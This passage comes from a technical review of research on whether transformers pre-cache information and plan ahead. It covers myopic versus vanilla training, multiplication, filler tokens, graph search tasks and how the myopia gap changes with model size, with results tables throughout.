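The myopic models evidently did not find this solution. When a reader asked whether more training would help, one of the paper's authors replied that a sudden drop in the myopic loss seemed unlikely, because it had never left its starting level while the vanilla loss had been at zero for most of the run. The myopic models may have failed because their training signal was weak. A position's own loss rewards it for computing one of the ten sines in its target, while the other nine act as noise. In vanilla training, the losses at up to ten later positions all reward storing the same sine.

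The large difference in loss shows that preparation was much easier to learn than the alternatives, but not that the alternatives were impossible. The probes are better evidence that the vanilla model pre-caches. After layer 1, they detected the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier numbers, which fits the pre-caching algorithm and rules out the breadcrumb version.

### Multiplication with extra zeros

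Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on multiplication, which is closer to something a language model might really have to do. They used formatting from *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), with one token per digit, the last digit first, and zeros added to bring all inputs to the same length. In this format, 58 × 67 = 3886 becomes

8 5 0 0 * 7 6 0 0 = 6 8 8 3 0 0 0 0

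Both kinds of model started from random weights and trained on 10 million examples with numbers of up to eight digits. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The vanilla model did better overall.

They then looked at the padding zeros. If no number has more than five digits but the format allows ten, the last five digits of each number are always zero. Predicting them takes almost no work, so a model could use its layers at those positions to start on the multiplication. The five zeros after the second number are the most useful for this, because the model has seen both numbers by then. The zeros at the end of the answer come too late to help.

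Wu and colleagues trained new models on numbers of up to five digits, padded either to five digits or to ten. The vanilla model became more accurate with the longer padding. The myopic model became much less accurate:

| Digits in the two numbers | Myopic accuracy, padded to 5 | Myopic accuracy, padded to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
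| 5 and 4 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Wu and colleagues attribute this to myopic training, which does not reward computation at the zeros, and to the longer input, which makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits. The vanilla model presumably has the same difficulty with attention, in which case the extra positions helped it more than the longer input hurt it. But they did not examine what the vanilla model computed at the zeros, so this evidence for pre-caching is less direct than the evidence from the sine task.

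In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a model with two layers and four heads that they had trained to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. The training examples at first included written intermediate steps, which they removed a few tokens at a time until only the question and the answer remained. The finished model got every test answer right.

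It did so by storing products of digits at earlier positions. If the two numbers are written last digit first, as a₀a₁a₂a₃ and b₀b₁b₂b₃, the third digit of the answer depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a carry. When the model read b₂, its first layer attended to the digit pairs for a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ and stored both products at b₂'s position. Several tokens later, as the model produced the third digit of the answer, its second layer retrieved them from that position. The token after b₂ is another digit of the question, and these products don't help predict it.

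### When training does not find the preparation

Wu and colleagues write that transformers precompute information when they must do so to minimise loss. Bai and colleagues found a counterexample. The same two-layer network, trained on questions and answers alone, got about 1% of the answers right. It learned the first two digits and the last one quickly, then the third, but never the four between the third and the last. The later losses did send a training signal back, but the model stayed stuck at a solution that didn't store the necessary products.

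A larger network, with 12 layers and 8 heads, did no better, but the two-layer network reached 99% once Bai and colleagues added a loss that trained it to represent the running sum behind each digit of the answer.

Wu and colleagues' myopic GPT-2 small, also with 12 layers, got 98% of four-digit products right with the shorter padding, even though its training did not reward preparation. So a missing incentive or ability to prepare can't fully explain why Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model failed. The training data probably matter a great deal. Bai and colleagues used 80,800 examples, all with four-digit numbers, whereas Wu and colleagues used 10 million, including many with shorter numbers, which may have let the model learn the easy cases first. Both wrote the digits in reverse, so digit order can't account for the difference, but other details of format might. *Positional Description Matters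 for Transformers Arithmetic* reports nearly perfect multiplication up to 12 digits after changing how the model represents positions and digits, in a setting where the usual training fails at four digits.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication doesn't inherently depend on distant digits, and that the distance comes from how the computation is laid out. In the long multiplication taught at school, each step involves two digits and a carry, all close together on the page. If this is right, whether multiplication requires preparation depends partly on the format and the architecture.

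The idea of using empty positions for hidden work comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), which also found that models may not learn to do this by themselves. In its main task, 3SUM, a model gets a list of short digit sequences and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, modulo 10. A row of dots separates the question from the answer. The model can use each dot to add one pair of inputs and look for a third that completes the sum, although this work doesn't help it predict the next dot.

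With 12 inputs of three digits each, a 34-million-parameter model was right every time with the dots. Without them, its accuracy was 66%, close to chance on this task, even after five times as many passes through the data. But the successful model had also trained on examples that spelled out the pairwise sums in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained models only on examples with dots, using a slightly longer version of the task, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as for models without dots.

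These failures make sense, because a later loss can strengthen an early computation only if the model already does some of it and it already helps a little. In the sine task, storing a rough value of one sine slightly improves ten later outputs. In 3SUM, by contrast, the model is scored on a single yes-or-no answer at the end, and getting one pairwise sum right hardly changes its chance of answering correctly.

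Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens, but *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that many newer large commercial models do benefit. When answering without written reasoning, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics. This suggests that some large models have learned to do useful computation at otherwise empty positions. Newer models differ from older ones in data and training methods as well as size, so the improvement cannot be credited to scale alone.

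### From forced tasks to text and larger models

The sine task shows that ordinary training can produce pre-caching, even when the stored value is rarely useful. Wu and colleagues designed the task to require pre-caching, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary text requires it. Models may need to prepare for some parts of language and not others. For example, Rofin and colleagues found that their tiny story models represented simple syntax about equally well with either kind of training, despite the large gap in loss.

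These experiments also don't show that preparation grows with model size. Wu and colleagues used one network for the sine task and one for multiplication. Bai and colleagues compared two model sizes, but both models failed under standard training.

On the sine task, the gap could well shrink in larger models. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, enough to fetch each of the ten previous numbers separately, and 3,072 hidden units per layer, or about 300 for each sine. In principle, a single layer of that size could run the brute-force algorithm quite accurately, and the model has 12 layers. A myopic model of this size would no longer lack the capacity for the algorithm, though it might still fail to learn it.

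The same reasoning applies to any fixed task. As a model grows, it can do more of the work when it needs the answer, so it gains less from starting early. Text is different because some of it is always too hard for the model to predict. A larger model may no longer need to prepare for the easy predictions, but it may become able to prepare for harder ones that a smaller model could not have handled at all. Experiments on text are needed to show which effect is stronger.

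## Graph and search tasks where next-token training can fail to produce lookahead

The failures on multiplication and 3SUM suggest that training can fail to produce useful preparation even when a model has the capacity for it. Graph problems are useful for studying this because the experimenter can set exactly how many steps ahead the model must look. The experimenter can also test directly whether a larger model succeeds where a smaller one fails.

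### The path-star task

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used path-star graphs, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a start node. The goal is the last node of one arm. The prompt lists all the edges in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and the arms are

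7 → 12 → 4 → 9

7 → 3 → 15 → 8

7 → 20 → 11 → 6

The answer is 7, 3, 15, 8. Only the step from 7 to 3 needs lookahead, because three edges leave node 7 and at most one leaves any other node. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards from 8, because the only edge into 8 comes from 15 and the only edge into 15 comes from 3.

This kind of lookahead is not necessarily pre-caching, because working out where the arms lead helps the model predict the next token, as with the chess moves discussed earlier. The loss at that position therefore rewards the lookahead directly.

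The trouble comes from the other steps. During training, the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts 15, it is already given the 3, so it only has to find the edge that starts at 3 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

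Without the shortcut, the losses at 15 and 8 would also train the model to trace the arm back from the goal. Once it has the shortcut, those losses are close to zero and provide almost no training signal, which leaves only the loss on the first step. That loss provides little signal for learning the backward steps, because a model that gets three of four right still lands on an arbitrary node and predicts no better than before. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner in this position has to search through a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the length of the arm. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations. Gradient descent is not a blind search, so the proof is more an explanation than a prediction, but it shows how this task differs from the sine task, where a rough value for one sine already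 helps a little.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples of a given graph shape until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of arms, which is the rate expected from choosing an arm at random. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the reversed path, which starts at the goal and needs no planning, largely solved the problem.

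Size made no difference here. A small transformer trained from scratch and a pretrained GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) both stayed at chance. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also stayed at chance.

### What makes the task learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure would affect more complex planning, such as writing a story whose backstory must be settled before its opening. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this and shows that small changes make the path-star task learnable with ordinary next-token training. The models had eight layers and saw 100 million freshly generated examples. They still failed on the original task, even with only two arms and nine nodes in all. On small graphs, however, they could succeed after any of these changes:

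- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier tokens during training
- sometimes naming a node partway along the arm as the goal
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain tree-shaped graphs and testing on path-star graphs

Naming a nearer goal or mixing path lengths leaves the shortcut available, so the shortcut can't fully explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that these changes break the task into parts. A model can learn to trace one edge by training on easy examples, then two, and so on, whereas the original task rewards only the complete procedure.

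Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that the difficulty lies in following the arms rather than choosing between them. The models first had to write out the first node of every arm paired with its last node, in sorted order. They succeeded in only 4 of 80 runs, even though the task required no choice between arms. They usually identified the right sets of nodes but could not match them up. The task became learnable when each arm's edges appeared in order in the prompt, so part of the difficulty comes from the one-way flow of information in a transformer.

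Changing what the model predicts can also help. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports chance accuracy for an ordinary next-token model on graphs with five arms, but near-perfect accuracy for models that can fill in the answer's tokens in other orders. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy for transformers that also learn to predict their own next hidden state. Training models to predict several future tokens at once is less dependable. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that a two-layer model trained this way learned to reason backwards from the goal on a very small graph, but *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that the method failed on graphs with five arms of length five, even with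 four prediction heads.

These successes make it unlikely that the original failure came from a lack of capacity, and a theoretical result supports this. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that for k ≥ 3, a transformer with k layers can implement a search that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. For eight layers that is 33 steps, provided the hidden states are wide enough for the graph. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but does not imply that training will find them.

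### Learning to search from unlimited examples

If mixing easy and hard cases helps, a carefully balanced mixture should do best. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) designed a balanced mixture for a broader class of graphs, in which paths can branch and rejoin but never form a loop. The model gets the edges, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path between them. They define an example's lookahead as the number of steps the model must search from the start to tell the right path from the wrong ones.

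Random graphs were poor training data because most require a lookahead of only one or two. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common, and added extra nodes and edges so that the model could not rely on simple clues, such as how many edges a node has. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on unseen graphs of up to 41 nodes. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also solve graphs that required a lookahead of 13 or 14, but not more.

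Altering individual attention weights and input features revealed how the successful models worked. The hidden state for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1 reaches 3 and node 3 reaches 5, the next layer can record that 1 reaches 5. The sets can double in size at every layer, so a few layers can cover a long path. Most of this computation happens at the positions of the edges, before the model has to answer.

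For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues then trained 14 eight-layer models from different random starting weights, each on 236 million examples. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Next they fixed the graphs at 31 nodes and trained models of widely different sizes. Larger models reached a first plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed to solve the task. The main experiments used transformers in which every position could attend to every other, but ordinary left-to-right transformers behaved the same way.

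More data did not solve the problem either, since the examples were generated without limit. What mattered was which examples the model saw.

When the models could write out their search step by step, larger ones did learn from fewer examples, but they used so much more computation per example that the total was no lower. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found a clearer benefit from size, with larger models learning more easily which nodes of a grid are connected. For grids with many dimensions, or graphs made of many separate chains, training on larger graphs helped more than using a larger model.

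All the models in Saparov and colleagues' experiments were small by current standards, and they allow that much larger ones might behave differently.

### From 1.6 million parameters to GPT-5.4

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this with large language models on star graphs. They asked only for the first step, so the models had no later tokens from which to learn the shortcut. Each model trained on arms of a single length, with no easier examples to build on. The length started at three edges, and a model moved on to the next length only if it had learned to do better than chance.

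| Model | Training examples | Longest arm learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

The small transformer still failed at four edges with 32 layers instead of 8, and with more attention heads or wider hidden states. This is consistent with the earlier failures on Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs of length five, which have four edges per arm. The result also shows again that models can fail without the shortcut.

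Larger language models did much better on graphs with many arms, but the distance they could reach along each arm grew slowly. Going from 1.6 million to 32 billion parameters, a factor of 20,000, added at most two steps. In both Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the 32-billion-parameter model reached one step further than the smaller one. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 at roughly the same size also added one step, so changes in training seem to matter as much as quadrupling model size.

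The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, because the larger models had far fewer training examples. This could hide some of the benefit of size, although Xu and colleagues report that more data did not raise the limit for the open models. Success also varied irregularly with the number of arms. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters learned five-edge arms when there were four or five of them, but not when there were two, three or ten. Chance probably affects whether a training run finds the method, so repeated runs might raise some of the limits.

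Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4, but with a few worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off, the model did better than chance up to seven edges. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o was clearly above chance only up to four. OpenAI has not published how the two models differ in size or data, so the improvement can't be attributed to scale.

Models could apply the method to longer arms than they could learn it on. Some trained on five-edge arms did better than chance on arms of up to eight edges, whereas training directly on six, seven or eight edges never worked. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward path, the models solved 20-edge arms after only 20 training updates. The researchers take this as support for monitoring written reasoning, because a model that cannot plan deeply in its hidden states has to write its plan out. However,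 the limit applies to methods that a model must discover from final answers alone. Saparov and colleagues' small models searched much further in a single pass once their training included easier cases.

### Measuring the plan inside the model

Accuracy shows whether a model found the path, but not what it had worked out before it started to write. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure this without a probe, since a powerful probe may do some of the work itself. Their method has three steps:

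1. They train a compressor, called a VQ-VAE, on the hidden states of a finished language model. It replaces a large block of hidden states with one entry from a short list of codes, chosen so that a second network can roughly reconstruct the block. For the grammar task described below, about 135,000 numbers become one of 256 codes.
2. They do the same for the final hidden state behind each token that the model goes on to write, using 64 codes.
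3. They count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information.

For codes A and B, the mutual information is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], over all pairs of codes a and b

The mutual information between two codes is zero if knowing one reveals nothing about the other, and it increases as one becomes more predictable from the other. In artificial data with known mutual information, the method ranked the cases correctly. The compression loses a lot of information, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within an experiment.

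They trained models the size of GPT-3 Small, about 125 million parameters, on two artificial tasks. The first was to continue sequences that follow a made-up grammar. In this task, the information that the prompt's hidden states shared with later tokens fell quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the next one. A model with 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline. The second task was to find a path through a graph. In this task, the shared information stayed high along the path. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

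Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in how much of the later text is fixed in advance. A grammar allows many continuations, and a model's hidden states can't determine which one it will write. In path-finding, the prompt almost fixes the answer, so even hidden states that only record the graph's edges would share some information with later steps.

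For natural text, they instead asked which earlier computations carry information about the next few tokens. In an eight-layer model trained on web pages, this information was concentrated in the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens, and most of it was already present at the final token. They did not measure a planning horizon on natural text and tested path-finding at only one model size.

The path-finding graphs also contained a second correct path and at least one decoy that led nowhere. For the cases the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much information its hidden states shared with the correct path it did not use and with a decoy. A ratio above 1 means the hidden states held more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

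| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above 1, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret as awareness of alternative branches. But part of this could come from simply looking up the goal's neighbours, since both correct paths end at the goal and the lookup would reveal one intermediate node on each. That is one of two intermediate nodes on a short path but one of four on a long path, so the lookup would also make the ratio higher for short paths.

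The accuracy of 0.60 on long paths is close to what guessing would give. The long-path graphs had two correct routes and one decoy, so a model that picked one of the three at random and followed it without error would be right about two-thirds of the time, or somewhat less with side branches. The next-token model may therefore have failed to learn which route to choose, much like the models on the path-star task. On short paths, with two correct routes and two decoys, guessing would give at most about one-half, and the model clearly did better. Training on several tokens raised long-path accuracy to 0.85 at the same model size, which again suggests that the training signal was the obstacle.

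### What the graph tasks imply for scale

These experiments are strong evidence that scale alone does not produce lookahead. When only a complete plan lowers the loss, adding parameters lets a model look at most a few steps further ahead, while changing the examples or the training objective can raise accuracy from chance to near-perfect at the same model size.

This may apply little to ordinary text, which probably seldom has the same all-or-nothing structure. Text contains short dependencies as well as long ones, so a model can learn to look one word ahead before it learns to look five ahead. Frydenlund argues that, for this reason, the path-star failure is unlikely to occur in complex tasks. Larger models could then gain lookahead from text even though they gain little on star graphs. Saparov and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their models were trained on a graded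 mixture of examples and extra parameters still brought no clear benefit. But those models had no pretraining and were thousands of times smaller than current language models, so they are weak evidence about larger scales.

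## The myopia gap on ordinary text as models grow

Model size could matter more on ordinary text than it did on star graphs. Wu and colleagues measured the myopia gap (a myopic model's loss minus a vanilla model's) on ordinary text, first in GPT-2 small and then in eight models of different sizes.

### The gap in GPT-2 small

They trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, from random weights on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens, about 294 million tokens in total. The text came from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and web passages. They also trained the two comparison models described earlier, one with a frozen past and one without context.

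| Model | What a position can read from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | States that later losses helped to shape | 3.28 |
| Myopic | States that only next-token losses shaped | 3.40 |
| Frozen past | The finished vanilla model's states | 3.26 |
| No context | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12. Since e^(−0.12) is about 0.89, the myopic model typically gives the correct token about 11% less probability than the vanilla model does. Access to earlier tokens lowers the vanilla model's loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05. The myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction (5.33 − 3.40), or about 94%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model of this size relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

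The frozen-past model does only 0.02 better than the vanilla model, even though it never has to prepare for later tokens. GPT-2 small therefore seems to lose little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones.

The gap may be more important than a figure of 94% makes it look. Much of the benefit of context comes from the last few words, which a model can use without elaborate preparation. The remaining 6% could include many of the harder predictions, which are the ones larger models improve on.

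We can also express the gap as a loss of parameters. Monea and colleagues trained standard transformers of five sizes on educational web pages. The loss fell by 0.249 between 53 and 131 million parameters, but only by 0.111 between 379 and 831 million. By interpolation, shrinking the 131-million-parameter model to 85 million would raise its loss by about 0.12, the size of the gap in the GPT-2 experiment. This is only a rough guide because the two experiments used different text and context lengths, but it suggests that myopic training raises the loss of GPT-2 small about as much as removing a third of its parameters would. Because each further reduction in loss takes more parameters, the same gap would be a bigger handicap for a larger model.

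### How the gap changes along a text

An average over 64 positions doesn't show where the myopic model falls short. To find out, Wu and colleagues moved a window along a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of old books, so that the same tokens appeared at many positions. Both models did worse on this unfamiliar text. The average loss was 4.67 for the vanilla model and 4.77 for the myopic one, a gap of 0.10, which is close to the original 0.12.

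The myopic model did better than the vanilla model at the start of the window, then fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew. This is what one would expect if the vanilla model pre-caches. The first position has no earlier text to read, so a lack of pre-cached information cannot hurt its prediction, and the myopic model can use all its layers to predict the next token. Later positions read from more and more earlier positions that computed nothing in advance for them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the damage may compound, because those earlier positions also lacked pre-cached information.

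The average gap of 0.10 includes the early positions where the myopic model was ahead, so the gap near the end of the window must be larger. Sequences of 64 tokens are too short to show whether it would keep growing in longer texts. If it did, myopic training would do more harm to models that read thousands of tokens. But it might level off, because most of the words that help to predict a token are close to it.

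### The Pythia models

The small gap might reflect the small size of GPT-2, so Wu and colleagues turned to eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models share a general design and differ mainly in size. The research group EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, code and other text.

They fine-tuned two copies of each model from its published weights, one with vanilla training and the other with myopic training, on the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile. They had trained GPT-2 from random weights, but did not do so here because 640 million tokens are too few to train the larger models from scratch.

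The gap in loss on held-out text widened with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. Wu and colleagues plot the losses but do not tabulate them. They conclude that pre-caching matters more as models grow and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. They even suggest that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot.

The fine-tuned models were also tested on four benchmarks. LAMBADA involves predicting the last word of a passage, which is hard without the wider context. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, while SciQ and ARC-Easy contain science questions. The results followed a similar pattern to the losses, with a wider gap in larger models.

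However, the benchmarks are only weak additional evidence that the gap grows. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time. If the smallest models score only a little above chance, myopic training cannot lower their scores much. The gap in scores could then widen with size even if myopic training harmed every model equally. Loss is the better measure here because it has no such floor.

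### Starting from vanilla weights

The two models in each Pythia pair began fine-tuning with identical weights, so the entire gap that Wu and colleagues measured developed during fine-tuning. Three processes could have affected its size.

Most directly, myopic training removes preparation that competes with the next prediction. If a hidden state stores something for later using capacity that could improve the next-token prediction, the myopic gradient pushes the weights to reallocate that capacity.

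The myopic gradient does not weaken preparation that does not raise the loss at the current position, but it does not maintain it either. Each update is noisy because it is computed from a small sample of text. In vanilla training, if this noise damages a stored feature, the loss at later positions rises and the gradient repairs the feature. Myopic training does not repair it, so the feature may slowly degrade. A short myopic run could leave much of it in place, and the gap would then understate the original model's pre-caching.

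Finally, the myopic model may learn other features that help predict the next token and are also useful later, which would narrow the gap again.

Unfinished fine-tuning could therefore bias the comparison in either direction. The 640 million tokens are about 46 per parameter for the smallest model but only 0.23 for the largest. If the small models had time to adapt to the loss of preparation and the large ones did not, the gap would widen with size even if pre-caching did not grow. But if the large models were still losing their preparation when training stopped, their true gap is larger than the measured one, and pre-caching grows faster with size than the results suggest.

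### Learning rates and batch sizes

The fine-tuning settings also varied with model size. Wu and colleagues list the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the batch size, the number of sequences per update. The other columns below follow from these figures and the amount of data.

| Parameters | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate × updates |
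|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.0004 | 512 | 20,000 | 46 | 7.8 |
| 31 million | 0.0004 | 512 | 20,000 | 21 | 7.8 |
| 70 million | 0.00012 | 512 | 20,000 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 160 million | 0.00012 | 512 | 20,000 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 410 million | 0.00012 | 256 | 39,000 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,000 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,000 | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.00008 | 64 | 156,000 | 0.2 | 12.5 |

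The last column multiplies the learning rate by the number of updates to give a rough limit on how far each weight could move. This works because Pythia's optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. The estimate ignores any variation in the learning rate during the run.

By this measure, the largest model could move its weights about five times as far as the 70-million-parameter model. Its updates were also noisier, because each was computed from 64 sequences instead of 512. So the larger models may have had more opportunity to lose features that myopic training does not maintain, even though they saw less text per parameter. This alone could make the gap widen with model size.

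The trend that Wu and colleagues describe begins at 70 million parameters, where the learning rate also drops by a factor of more than three. The two smaller models, which apparently don't fit the trend, had the higher rate. This is a reason to suspect that the size of the gap depends on the fine-tuning settings, though it could be a coincidence, and very small models may behave differently for other reasons.

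### What supports the growth with size

In the table, the models with 70 and 160 million parameters had the same learning rate and batch size as each other, as did those with 1 and 1.4 billion, so comparisons within these pairs are fairer. If the gap widened with each larger model from 70 million parameters up, as Wu and colleagues' description implies, these settings cannot explain the increase within either pair. But the amount of text per parameter fell from the smaller to the larger model, by more than half in the first pair and by less than a third in the second.

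The settings also can't easily explain why there is a gap at all. At each size, both copies started from the same weights and trained on the same text with the same learning rate and batch size. If the original models had relied only on breadcrumbs, the myopic gradient would have kept reinforcing the features that mattered, and the two copies should have ended with similar losses. The doubts are therefore more about how fast the gap grows with size than about whether the larger models pre-cache.

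The short sequences probably hide some of the gap's growth. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the models may have learned to store information for use hundreds of tokens later. A 64-token sequence ends before that information would be used, so losing it does not raise the loss. If larger models prepare further ahead, the test misses more of their preparation.

The meaning of a wider gap is less clear. Larger models usually benefit more from context, so myopic training can raise their loss by more. Suppose context lowers the loss by 2.05 in a small model and by 2.5 in a large one, and that myopic training removes 6% of the benefit in each. The gaps would be 0.12 and 0.15. Preparation would lower the large model's loss by more, but it would account for the same share of the benefit from context in both models. Wu and colleagues trained a model without context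 only for GPT-2, so their Pythia results can't show whether a wider gap reflects a larger share or only a larger benefit from context.

The Pythia results make it more likely than not that pre-caching grows with model size between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They are much weaker evidence about how fast it grows, and extending the trend to today's largest models would be speculative.

### A larger gap in a much smaller model

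Rofin and colleagues found a large myopia gap in models far smaller than GPT-2, which suggests that size is not the main influence on the gap. They trained tiny models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The myopic models had an average loss of 3.29 and the vanilla models 2.53, a gap of 0.76. At that gap, the myopic model typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that the vanilla model does.

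| | GPT-2 small (Wu and colleagues) | TinyStories model (Rofin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers per hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Parameters outside the word embeddings | About 85 million | About 0.8 million |
| Sequence length | 64 | 64 |
| Updates | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens processed | 294 million | 66 million |
| Vanilla loss | 3.28 | 2.53 ± 0.10 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 ± 0.02 |
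| Gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Rofin and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds, and the runs varied little compared with the gap, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Training from random weights is not a plausible explanation either, because Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 from scratch. It may explain part of the difference from the Pythia experiments, though, because the myopic Pythia models started with features from vanilla training that they might never have learned by themselves. This would make their gaps smaller.

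The placement of the gradient cut is a more likely cause. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after the keys and values, which may have left their myopic models bad at retrieving breadcrumbs as well as unable to learn pre-caching. Their training curves show a much higher myopic loss from very early on, which fits a retrieval problem because that would affect even simple uses of context.

It also fits with models learning breadcrumbs more slowly under myopic training, since the story models trained for only 1,000 updates, about a ninth as many as the GPT-2 models. With longer training, the myopic story models might have caught up somewhat, although the vanilla models would probably have improved too.

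Preparation may help more on children's stories than on web text. The stories use a small vocabulary and mention the same characters and objects repeatedly. Once a model has learned the simple grammar, much of the remaining uncertainty is about which character or object comes next, and it's often one that appeared earlier in the story. Induction heads, which depend on stored features, help predict this repetition. Web text probably contains more words that preparation wouldn't help predict. Rofin and colleagues don't report the loss of a model without context, so we can't compare how much of the benefit of context each myopic model kept.

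Finally, the model's small size could have widened the gap. With only four layers, a model can compute little at each token, so it gains more from results stored at earlier tokens. The gap might therefore shrink with size on simple stories like these, even if it widens on varied text like the Pile. Training models of several sizes on the same stories would test this.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. Their result shows that myopic training can make models much worse at natural language, which the GPT-2 result alone would not suggest. But the gap may reflect poor retrieval and slow learning as well as lost preparation. Even when two experiments use sequences of the same length, the smaller model's gap can be six times the larger model's, so comparing results across papers reveals almost nothing about the effect of scale. Only comparisons within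 one series of models, such as Pythia, can show how the gap changes with size.

### A related comparison at five sizes

Monea and colleagues produced the closest extension of the scale comparison since 2024, changing the architecture instead of training myopic models. In a standard transformer, the same column predicts the next token and stores information for later positions. They inserted an extra column after each token to make the prediction. Later positions can always read the token's own column, but lose access to the prediction column after 64 tokens. If storing and predicting compete for the same capacity, separating them should lower the loss.

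This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the Pythia comparison, because Monea and colleagues trained every model from random weights and used the same data, batch size and peak learning rate throughout. Tokens per parameter still fell with size, from about 380 to 12. The separated design beat the standard one at all five sizes, and its advantage grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

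The extra column also gives the model more computation before each prediction, so this result may not be independent support for growth with scale. To control for this, Monea and colleagues trained another version that has the extra column but uses it for both prediction and long-term storage. Comparing it with the other two designs divides the advantage into a part from extra computation and a part from separating prediction and storage. Some rows differ from the exact sum by 0.001 because of rounding.

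| Parameters | Total advantage over the standard design | From extra computation | From separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.020 |

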